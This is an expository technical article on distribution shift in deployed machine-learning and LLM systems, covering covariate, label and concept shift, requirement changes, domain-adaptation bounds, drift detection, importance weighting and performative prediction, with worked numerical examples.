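# Stationarity Assumptions in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems and Distribution Shift Under Changing User Requirements

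## What is assumed to stay the same when a model is released

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A *distribution* describes how often each kind of thing occurs, such as the share of a chatbot's requests that are short factual questions and the share that ask for a finished spreadsheet. Statisticians call a distribution stationary when it does not change over time. An organisation that measures a model's quality before release and relies on that figure for the following year assumes stationarity, even if unknowingly.

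Spam filters, credit scores and large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, all rely on this assumption. It can fail because the requests change, the system that answers them changes, or people come to expect something else of the answers. These failures look much alike from outside, since in each case fewer users get what they need. But they require quite different measurements and repairs, so it helps to distinguish them from the start.

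### From training to release

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Since a model can fit its examples by memorising them, engineers keep part of the data out of training and measure quality only on this held-out data, or test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as depending on the "one simple trick" of letting model builders do what they like with the training set and ranking the results on the test set.

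If the score is good enough, the engineers release the model, and its weights normally stay fixed until the next release. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes someone who trains a cat detector on pictures of cats and dogs, builds it into a door that admits only cats, and never updates it. By default, the chapter assumes that the animals at the door come from the same distribution as the pictures.

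A company that builds on somebody else's language model usually relies on a hosted model, which customers reach through the provider's service and which the provider can withdraw. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), who run a question-answering product at the software company Verint, report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that models are withdrawn and replaced roughly every 12 months. The consultants Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, put a model's life at 12 to 18 months. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), at Tursio, which makes search software for companies, report in *Prompt Migration* that they had a year's notice of one model's withdrawal and three months' notice for the model that replaced it.

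Engineers trust a test score for the same reason they would trust an opinion poll. They treat the test requests as an independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) sample, meaning that every request comes from the same distribution and that knowing one request doesn't help predict the next. If 880 out of 1,000 such requests get an acceptable answer, the true share in that distribution is very probably between 86% and 90%. The real margin is wider if the requests aren't independent. For example, a thousand requests from ten customers who keep asking variants of one question carry much less information than a thousand from strangers. Even with a perfect sample, the margin covers only chance error in drawing from one distribution at one time. A test set ten times as large would narrow the margin but would not account for later changes in what users send.

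### The share of acceptable outputs

Three things determine how well a released model serves its users at a given time t:

A_t = Σ_x p_t(x) · Σ_y π_t(y | x) · u_t(x, y)

Here x is a request, y is an output, and A_t is the share of outputs that are acceptable. The request distribution p_t(x) is the frequency of request x. The served model π_t(y | x) is the probability that request x produces output y. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one request can produce different outputs. The requirement u_t(x, y) is 1 if y is an acceptable answer to x, 0 if it is not, and in between if the request alone doesn't determine which answer is right. The inner sum is the chance of an acceptable output on one request, and the outer sum averages those chances over all requests, weighted by how often each arrives.

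Textbooks usually work with the complement of this quantity, *risk*, which is the average loss over a distribution. If the loss is 1 for every unacceptable output and 0 otherwise, the risk is 1 − A_t. The standard treatment omits the subscript t, which matters here because A_t can change after release. A test before release estimates A_0. Using A_0 to forecast A_t assumes that p, π and u stay the same or that their changes cancel out, and the second is not a safe assumption.

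Fixed weights alone do not guarantee that the middle factor, π, stays the same. In a product built on a language model, π also depends on the prompt (standing instructions that the product's makers place before the user's request), and often on tools and a collection of documents from which the system retrieves material. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that changes to prompts, tools or execution logic can alter a system's behaviour. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds changes to the document collection and new model versions from the provider, who may also alter a hosted model without announcing it. The behaviour of a regulated product can therefore change even though its makers have not touched its code.

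Now hold π completely still. The output distribution can move all the same, because the frequency of output y is

q_t(y) = Σ_x p_t(x) · π_t(y | x)

and p_t is part of it. Imagine an assistant that answers every short question with a paragraph and every multi-step task with a plan several pages long. If tasks grow from a fifth of the requests to half, then long plans grow from a fifth of the outputs to half. Somebody who looked only at the outputs might conclude that the model had become wordier, when on any given request it does exactly what it did before. Note also that u does not occur in this second formula. If users change their minds about what they want while their requests stay the same, the outputs stay the same too, and no amount of staring at them will reveal that anything has happened.

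In an invented example, short questions make up 80% of an assistant's requests at release, and 95% of the answers to them are acceptable. Multi-step tasks make up the other 20%, with 60% acceptable. The overall share of acceptable answers is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88. Users then discover that the assistant can do bigger jobs, and the mix shifts to half short questions and half multi-step tasks. Later they also begin to require sources, which many of the short answers lack.

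| | Short questions, share of requests | Short questions, acceptable | Multi-step tasks, share of requests | Multi-step tasks, acceptable | Total acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 80% | 95% | 20% | 60% | 88% |
| After the mix of requests changes | 50% | 95% | 50% | 60% | 77.5% |
| After users also require sources | 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

The model's weights are the same at every stage in this table, so if the team reruns its original test set with its original marking scheme, it will get 88% each time, apart from noise.

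The team could have calculated the fall to 77.5% before anyone complained. It already had the success rate for each type of request, so it only needed to count the incoming requests of each type, without grading any new answers. This works only if the short questions are still of the same kind, because the counts don't reveal a shift within a type. The team could not have calculated the fall to 65% this way. Someone has to learn that users now want sources, and then grade answers again under the new rule.

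How much of the 23-point drop is attributed to each change depends on the order of events. The new mix came first and lowered the total by 10.5 points, and the new requirement then lowered it by another 12.5. Had the demand for sources come first, the total would have dropped from 88% to 68%, and the new mix would have taken off only another three points, because short questions would by then have lost most of their advantage. A team that sees 65% at the end of the year and doesn't know which change came first cannot divide the drop between them in a unique way.

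### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers have standard names for some of these changes, and *Environment and Distribution Shift* defines them. In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. The chapter illustrates this with a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". In the formula, p changes while u stays the same, as in the first step of the example above.

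Label shift occurs when the classes become more or less common while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. The chapter recommends the idea for cases in which the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Label shift usually changes u as well as p. Suppose a phrase occurs in 90% of spam messages and 2% of legitimate ones. When half of all mail is spam, about 98% of the messages containing the phrase are spam. If spam falls to a tenth of all mail, that figure drops to about 83%. The phrase is still as common within each class as before, but a message containing it is less likely to be spam, so u has changed along with p. The exception is when the input determines the class with certainty. Then u stays the same and, as the chapter points out, label shift and covariate shift can hold together.

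In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, which affects u directly. Much of the literature calls this *concept drift*, even when the change happens overnight. A_t is calculated the same way whether the change happens gradually or in one step, but the chances of adapting to it differ.

These three terms describe changes in the world around a fixed model. None of them covers replacing the model itself, which changes π.

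### When the facts change and when people want something else

Two different kinds of event can change u. For example, people might ask a benefits office's assistant, "How much may I earn before my payments stop?" If parliament raises the limit, the old answer becomes false, which is concept shift in the ordinary sense. A requirement change occurs if the office decides that every answer must cite the relevant regulation. The old answer is then still true but no longer good enough.

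Software engineers who specialise in requirements have long had a notation that keeps these apart. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, take it over from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson and apply it to machine learning:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, which are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. S is the specification of how the machine must behave, and R is the requirement, or what people want to be true once the machine is running. The line means that if D holds and the machine satisfies S, then R follows. In the earlier formula, S corresponds to the served model π, D to the situations that occur (p) and the factual part of u, and R to the part of u that depends on what people want.

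The notation helps distinguish the three repairs that Bennaceur and colleagues allow when a system fails: changing the system so that it meets the old requirement again, restating the requirement, or narrowing the conditions in which anyone should rely on the system. They tested automatic braking in a driving simulator and found scenarios in which the car failed to brake properly for children, who appear small to the camera, or in bad weather. They read the failures in extreme fog as a sign that nobody had defined the limits of the domain clearly enough. An explicit limit is better than an unstated assumption about visibility, though adding one may cause some unease because it changes the conditions in which the car is supposed to work and leaves the car itself unchanged. The simulator test is simpler in one respect, because everyone agrees on the requirement "do not hit pedestrians" and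 it does not change from month to month.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* does not distinguish between the two kinds of change. It says that concept shift arises when the definitions of labels change, as with diagnostic criteria for mental illness, what is considered fashionable, and job titles. Some of these changes are decisions, as when psychiatrists redefine a diagnosis although their patients have not changed. The chapter's extreme case, in which the task changes from telling cats from dogs to telling white animals from black ones, is purely a requirement change because the animals stay the same. For that case, the chapter recommends collecting new labels and training from scratch.

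Someone running a system can look up a new earnings limit, which has a date and a published text, but a new wish may exist only in the heads of a few managers. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the best documented example. It follows the building of a classifier for Brazil's national participation platform over 15 months. The classifier was meant to sort more than 60,000 citizen proposals by theme. At first the team let an algorithm group the proposals into topics, and no requirement specified whose vocabulary the themes should follow. When the team asked for a vocabulary, it was pointed to a taxonomy used across the federal administration. The team first used the taxonomy for comparison, then came to judge its topics by it. This helped push the project towards a different method, so that the categories would match the terms in which managers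 report on policy.

The proposals stayed the same throughout, but a grouping that would have passed early in the project would have failed later. No requirements document recorded the switch, so the researchers had to piece it together from scripts, presentations and meeting notes. The project had formalised only 40% of the 95 requirements and criteria they reconstructed, and the people involved never shared a threshold for what counted as good enough. This is one project, studied partly by its own members (the first author was an engineer on the team), and the switch happened while the system was still being built, so it doesn't show how much such a change would harm a system already in use. It does show how easily a change can go unrecorded in the requirements documents, where an engineer would look for it.

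### Where engineers build the assumption in

Engineers introduce the assumption of stationarity through ordinary decisions, most of them sensible at the time, and hardly ever state it in a design document. The standard historical source is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by a group of Google engineers. It borrows the term *technical debt*, programmers' metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts create later. "Experience has shown that the external world is rarely stable," they wrote, and they listed the parts of a system that break as a result. The paper reports their experience and doesn't count how often each failure happens. Most of the problems they listed still occur in current practice with language models.

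Many teams use a release gate, a minimum test score that a new version must reach before it ships. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams that build on LLMs increasingly write their requirements in forms a computer can run, namely "golden" datasets of reference examples, scoring rubrics and threshold policies. These requirements are easier to check than meeting notes, but they can become outdated. The dataset contains the kinds of requests users made when it was written, and the rubric reflects what they wanted then. Both stay the same until someone notices that they need revision.

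Working under time pressure, Casey and colleagues had to replace the model behind a Verint service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. As a release gate, they compared each candidate with the outgoing model on 200 questions from each of two public collections, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and on 51 from an internal set. They then dropped SQuAD because it had produced too few wrong answers to calibrate their automatic grader. About four fifths of the remaining 251 questions came from HotpotQA, although they warn that public datasets are often poorly aligned with the company's domains. Their uncertainty intervals account for the small samples and the grader's mistakes, but not for the possibility that customers ask different things from HotpotQA.

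The gate is less universal than the engineering literature might suggest. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 deployments of agents, which are LLM systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Three quarters of the teams had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. An A/B test uses current requests from current users, so the team has to assume stationarity only between the experiment and the time someone relies on its result. The sample dates from 2025 and leans towards the researchers' professional networks, so the three-quarters figure should not be taken as an industry average.

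**Fixed decision thresholds.** A spam filter gives each message a score and sends those above a threshold to the spam folder. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers often set such thresholds by hand, and that an old threshold may be wrong once the model updates on new data. Even if the model stays the same, a fixed rule can become less accurate when the share of spam changes. In the example above, a rule that sends every message with the telltale phrase to the spam folder is wrong about 2% of the time when half the mail is spam, and about 17% of the time when a tenth of it is. Sculley and colleagues mention having the system learn its thresholds from held-out data, which helps as long as somebody keeps that data current.

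Prompts can depend on the model they were written for, though how much they do varies considerably between products. Most of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model and steered it with instructions that people had written and refined by hand. The researchers found that prompts, the surrounding code and even the evaluations become tied to a specific model's behaviour, and one team had to keep an old model running beside the new one for this reason. At Tursio, prompts that passed 100% of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. This comparison somewhat favours GPT-4-32k, because the company had spent two years fitting its prompts to that model. After rewriting the prompts for GPT-4.1, Tripathi and colleagues got back to 100%. However, Casey and colleagues found that their old prompt worked surprisingly well on other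 models, and that neither hand-written nor automatic rewrites produced anything clearly better.

Some of what is assumed to stay the same is hard to see because a model can meet users' needs without anyone having asked it to. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared requirements stated in a prompt with requirements left to the model's default behavior. After a switch to a newer model in the same family, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A default behavior such as mentioning how to reach customer support may satisfy users for a year before anyone discovers that it was a requirement.

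**Programs that read the output.** Verint's product requires each answer in XML, a format with labelled fields, including a flag for "cannot answer". The team eliminated two of OpenAI's open models early in the selection because they could not keep to the format consistently. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, which the team quickly fixed by adding correctly formatted examples to the prompt. At Tursio, GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned the wrong format, which caused errors in the parser, the program that splits an output into its parts. For a parser, u is so strict that an answer any human reader would accept can score zero.

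Errors of this sort at least tend to be easy to notice. Sculley and colleagues worried more about *undeclared consumers*, other systems that use a model's output as input without the model owners' knowledge. Even an improvement to the model can then harm a system that the model's owners have never heard of.

Badagi and colleagues reject testing only at release. They recommend running the full set of prompt tests at least daily and flagging any prompt whose score has fallen by more than 5% over seven days. This is a good way to catch a change in π, but it holds the requests and the marking scheme constant by design. In the example above, the test score would therefore stay at 88% while the real figure fell to 65%. They also advise adding a test case for every failure found in production, which does bring in new requests and expectations, but only one incident at a time and after the failure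 has happened.

Grading can also change by accident, because many teams now use a language model to grade. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a later version of the model may grade the same material differently, and that a provider may retire the old version before anyone can compare the two. A score may therefore fall because the grader changed.

Sculley and colleagues proposed checking a system against the outside world by comparing how often it predicts each label with how often that label occurs. They called this check surprisingly useful, but acknowledged that a model could pass it by ignoring its inputs and predicting the average. The check also requires true labels, which are available more or less automatically for spam or ad clicks but generally not for answers to questions like "how should I reorganise my department?"

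## What learning theory guarantees when distributions differ

Learning theory explains why true labels are so hard to do without. Its guarantees bound the gap between a model's error in testing and its error in deployment. When the distribution has changed, each guarantee either assumes that the correct label for each input has stayed the same or includes a quantity that nobody can measure without labeling new data.

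### What a held-out score guarantees

Suppose a team draws n requests independently from the request distribution at release and finds that a share Â of the answers is acceptable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that Â misses the true share A_0 by a margin m or more:

P(|Â − A_0| ≥ m) ≤ 2 exp(−2nm²)

For 1,000 requests and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A team that observes 88% can be 95% confident that the true share lies between 83.7% and 92.3%. This range is wider than the 86% to 90% given earlier, which relies on an approximation, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly for any sample size. The margin applies only if the team chose the model before looking at the test results. If it picks the best of 20 candidates by their test scores, the margin grows to 5.8 points.

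The inequality compares a sample with the distribution it came from. To say anything about a later time t, the team has to add a second term:

|Â − A_t| ≤ |Â − A_0| + |A_0 − A_t|

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. In the assistant example, the second term is 10.5 points after the mix of requests changes and 23 points after users also require sources. Substituting A_t for A_0 is the step that fails, and most of the theory assumes it is valid. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) points out that most statistical learning guarantees assume the environment does not change.

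### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known limit on the second term comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a yes-or-no classifier h that training selects from some fixed class of models, such as all possible settings of one network's weights. The *source* is the distribution that supplied the training data, and the *target* is the one the classifier meets in use. Writing err_S and err_T for the error rates on the two, they prove that

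err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d + λ

The first term is the ordinary source error. The second, half the *divergence* d, measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of models. A change in the inputs that doesn't affect any model's answers therefore doesn't add to d. Estimating d requires no labels, and a common approximation is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measure its accuracy.

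The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any model in the class achieves. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both, and we can't expect training on the source alone to produce a good model for the target.

The proof is short. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
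2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

The bound is usually a poor numerical forecast and is more useful as a list of the quantities that have to stay small. Estimating d from finite samples adds an allowance that depends on the class's VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way). For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, the allowance is about 57 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and still about 7 points with a million from each. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so their allowances are larger for the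 same number of inputs.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can rely on a small divergence alone or a small λ alone, unless it sees labels from the target. In one of their examples, source points, all labelled 0, alternate with target points, all labelled 1, at tiny regular intervals along a line. Because the points are so close together, d is almost zero for rules with a single cut-off, yet such a rule can be perfect on the source and wrong on nearly every target case.

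This example satisfies the definition of covariate shift only because no input occurs in both sets, so no input has two different right answers. Requests to a language model also seldom repeat word for word, so knowing that the same request still has the same right answer may reveal little about new requests.

Recent work has tightened the bound without removing λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the source-error term for predictors that meet an extra condition. On the new inputs, the predictor must disagree with each model in the class at most slightly more often than that model errs in training. Suppose the distribution has not changed and the best model in the class errs on 5% of cases. Then λ is 10%, because it adds that model's error on both distributions. The older bound on that model's error is 15%, while the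 new bound for a predictor that meets the condition is about 10%. *ODD* (2025), which bounds the error using disagreement between classifiers on unlabelled data, also retains λ.

Another approach replaces λ with something measurable. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that earlier definitions of a change in the right answers could not be estimated from data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives a bound with one term for the change in inputs and another for the change in the right answers, and an engineer can estimate both from finite samples. But the second term compares the labels of matched source and target cases, so somebody still has to label the target cases.

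### Why inputs cannot reveal a new requirement

A requirement change can raise λ while the divergence stays at zero. For example, a support office might use a classifier to mark incoming emails as urgent or not urgent. Complaints make up 12% of the mail and have never counted as urgent, but the managers decide that they now do. The mail is the same as before, so the divergence is zero. Any classifier will be wrong about each complaint under either the old rule or the new one, so its two error rates add up to at least 12%, which makes λ at least 12%. A classifier that was perfect under the old rule is now wrong about 12% of the mail.

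No monitoring of the inputs can detect this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why. The distribution of any statistic calculated from the inputs depends only on the input distribution, so it cannot change unless the input distribution does. The same is true of a fixed model's outputs and confidence scores.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows the source distribution and the target's input distribution exactly can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if further assumptions determine the correct labels for the target inputs.

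They nevertheless offer a practical method, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the measured accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimated accuracy. In their experiments on shifts such as corrupted images and new subpopulations, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the support office, the method would return the same estimate before and after the managers' decision.

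The learners that Stavropoulos studies may refuse to produce a model when they detect a shift, but they must produce one when the training and target inputs have the same distribution. They would therefore produce one in the support office, with a guarantee that includes the 12%.

A method that uses no labels can detect concept drift only when the inputs change along with the right answers. This limit applies even to the American Express method that Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) present in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, which they say accurately detects concept drift. *Label-Free Detection* cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues that confirmed the limit for fully unsupervised detectors. In practice, the inputs and the right answers often do change together. For example, users who want sources may start asking for them, and a monitor could pick up the new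 wording. But a decision made in a managers' meeting may not change the inputs at all.

The reliable remedy is to grade some new answers by the current rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 randomly chosen requests are enough to estimate the current share of acceptable answers to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is precise enough to distinguish 65% from 88%.

A team can also retrain on a mixture of old and new labels. Ben-David and colleagues show in their work on different domains that if the new labels get weight α and the old ones 1 − α, the mixture's error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the support office, with λ at 12% and equal weights, the two errors can differ by up to 6 points.

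### Reweighting an old test

When only the mix of requests has changed, a team can reuse its old test results. Let a(x) be the chance of an acceptable answer to request x, and assume that it is the same now as at release. Multiplying and dividing by the old frequency p_0(x) gives

A_t = Σ_x p_t(x) · a(x) = Σ_x p_0(x) · [p_t(x) / p_0(x)] · a(x)

The right-hand side averages over the old distribution, weighting each request by w(x) = p_t(x)/p_0(x). This method is called *importance weighting*.

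In the assistant example, short questions fell from 80% of requests to 50%, so each short question in the old test gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Multi-step tasks rose from 20% to 50% and get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A test of 1,000 requests would have contained 800 short questions, with 760 acceptable answers, and 200 tasks, with 120 acceptable answers. The reweighted score is

(0.625 × 760 + 2.5 × 120) / 1,000 = 77.5%

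This is the correct figure, but it is less precise than the original score because it depends heavily on only 200 tasks. A common rule of thumb for the loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², summed over the test cases. Here it is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, or 64% of the real sample. Larger changes reduce it far more. If tasks had been 1% of the test and then grew to half of all requests, the effective sample size would be about 40 out of 1,000.

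The weights can't be computed for a kind of request that was absent from the test, because p_0(x) is zero there and the ratio is undefined. Suppose a tenth of requests are now for video editing, while the rest are split evenly between short questions and tasks. The old test covers only the latter 90% of requests, which contribute 0.9 × 77.5% = 69.75 points. The video requests could add 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 69.75% and 79.75%, and more data from the old test can't narrow that range.

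A changed requirement is worse because the calculation still runs without an error. The weights correct p, but a(x) still contains the old u. After users start requiring sources, the reweighted score stays at 77.5%, although the true score is 65%.

Reweighting training data can also make a model worse. *Impossibility Theorems*, by Ben-David and colleagues, describes pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the model in one and badly damages it in the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* adds that even under covariate shift, guarantees require prohibitively large samples unless the engineer has strong prior knowledge of the task.

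### Correcting for label shift

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate the new class frequencies under label shift from the classifier's outputs. They imagine a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then, one January, 5%. Correcting the 5% for the classifier's known error rates gives an estimate of the true rate.

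The spam rule from the previous section flags a phrase found in 90% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. If s is the share of spam, the rule flags 0.9s + 0.02(1 − s) of all messages, so we can calculate s from the flagged share. When the flagged share falls to 10.8%, s is 10%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The method needs training examples of every class, and it fails if the classifier can't tell the classes apart, because the equations then have no unique solution.

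It also needs the label-shift assumption to be true. When half the mail was spam, the rule flagged 46% of messages and was wrong about 6% of all mail. If the drop in flagged messages to 10.8% is label shift, the rule's error falls to 2.8%. If it is covariate shift, messages with the phrase are as likely to be spam as before, as are messages without it, and the error rises to 8.5%. The monitor shows the same drop in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right for both kinds of shift.

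### When the model changes its own data

The assistant's users moved on to multi-step tasks because they discovered that it could do them, so the release helped to change the requests. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of such cases. Its main example is a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it judges them to be risky, which makes default more likely.

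Let θ stand for a model's weights, D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z. A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ)

No other model has a lower average loss on the data that result from deploying θ_PS. A team that retrains on those data will get the same model back.

Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and the curvature γ measures how steeply the loss must rise on either side of its minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

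ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

A simplified coin-tossing problem from the paper illustrates repeated retraining. Each case has a feature X of +1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX. With suitable constants, the true probability is ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ)X, so a larger θ moves the true probability further from ½. Once a model with parameter θ is deployed, the best parameter for the resulting data is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from zero, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards the stable point 0.25, where retraining leaves θ unchanged.

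The model with the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*, has θ = ⅓. It does better partly because it pushes outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict. For a lender, this could mean making some customers default more often, so the optimal model isn't necessarily desirable.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a model might forecast congestion on a road as a number between 0 and 1. Drivers stay away if the forecast is ½ or more, which leaves the road clear (0), and they all come if it is lower, which jams it (1). A team that always retrains on the latest data will then forecast 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. This happens because drivers' behaviour jumps at ½, so no finite ε can bound their response to a small change in the forecast.

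Such jumps are common wherever people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that threshold. Even without jumps, strong reactions can make a stable model hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just beyond the convergence condition, finding even an approximately stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a family of fixed-point problems with no known efficient general method.

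Farina and Perdomo get around both obstacles by letting the team choose at random among several models. If an algorithm's average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then a random choice among the models it has produced becomes stable, however people react. In the traffic example, it is enough to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. The forecasts then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and settle around 0.5 instead of swinging endlessly. Stability removes the incentive to retrain but doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, and here a driver learns nothing from a permanent forecast of about 50%.

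The original theory also assumes stationarity, but in people's reactions rather than in the data. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model produce the same data whenever it is deployed. Farina and Perdomo extend this result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which allows for habits that build up over time. The extension would still not cover a change in the law or a new manager's wishes.

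### How large the shifts are

None of these theorems contains an estimate of how much real requests, requirements or reactions change, since the divergence, λ and ε are all unknowns. When Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on credit scoring, they used real financial records but simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula and chose ε themselves. That was reasonable for testing whether retraining converges, but it isn't evidence of how strongly actual borrowers react. The formulas in this section are as consistent with a decline of two points over a year as with the 23 points in the assistant example.

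## How an abrupt shift differs from gradual drift

A 23-point fall can happen overnight or build up over a year. The bounds in the previous section are the same either way, because they depend only on the two distributions being compared and not on how one turned into the other. The difference matters a lot to the team that runs the model, because last week's data still approximately describe current conditions during a slow decline but may not after a sudden fall. Slow declines, however, are much harder to notice.

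### Kinds of drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses "drift" for abrupt changes as well as slow ones, and sorts it into four patterns. Drift is *sudden* when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and *incremental* when a sensor slowly wears out, passing through many intermediate states. It is *gradual* when the old and the new alternate for a while, as when a reader of property news becomes more interested in holiday homes but keeps returning to news about ordinary homes. It is *recurring* when an earlier state returns, as in fashion. A single anomalous measurement is an outlier and requires no adaptation.

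These names invite confusion. Most people would call the worn-out sensor a case of gradual drift, and gradual drift in that everyday sense (change in many small steps) is closer to what Gama and colleagues call incremental. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, complain that earlier definitions of gradual drift could not settle which of several plotted curves counted as gradual. They propose measurements instead. If dist(t, u) is the distance between the distributions at times t and u, then

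magnitude = dist(t, u)

duration = u − t

path length = the sum of the distances over ever shorter steps from t to u

average rate = path length / duration

In the assistant example, short questions fell from 80% of requests to 50%. If we measure distance as half the sum of the absolute changes in frequency, the magnitude of the shift is 0.3. If the shift is spread evenly over 300 days, its rate is 0.001 a day. If requests later return to their original mix, the magnitude over the whole period is zero, but the path length is 0.6.

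Webb and colleagues call a change abrupt if the time between one stable period and the next is below some limit, which they leave to whoever applies the definition. A sensible limit depends on how fast labelled data come in. A two-week change is over before a team that grades 20 outputs a day has 300 new grades, but it is slow for a team that grades 20,000 a day.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose a team estimates the current share of acceptable outputs by averaging its last n graded outputs. (It needs grades because, as explained above, inputs alone can't reveal a new requirement.) A short window gives a noisy estimate, and a long one includes out-of-date cases. If we ignore constants, the sampling error is about 1/√n. If the distribution moves by at most D per case, the staleness is at most about nD, so

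error ≤ 1/√n + nD

As n increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. They are equal when n = D^(−2/3), and each is then D^(1/3). With D = 0.0001, the window is about 464 cases long and each term is about 0.046, for a total of 0.093. The total is smallest at 292 cases, where it is 0.088, so the precise window length hardly matters.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace this work back to Helmbold and Long in 1991 and to Bartlett in 1992, who introduced the assumption of a known limit on the drift per step. The same trade-off applies to training a classifier. The best window is about (ν/D²)^(1/3) cases, where ν is the VC dimension, and the error is about (νD)^(1/3). Under that assumption, no method can guarantee an error lower by more than a constant factor. The error grows fairly slowly with the speed of drift.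 If D increases eightfold, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its size and the error doubles.

The assistant would have lost 20 points if users had demanded sources before the mix of requests changed. Suppose the acceptable share falls gradually from 88% to 68% over 2,000 outputs, or 0.0001 per output. The estimate from a 464-output window is then out of date by at most 4.6 points, and by only about half that if the decline is steady. If the share instead falls 20 points in one step, the estimate is initially off by the full 20 points, and the error takes 464 new outputs to clear.

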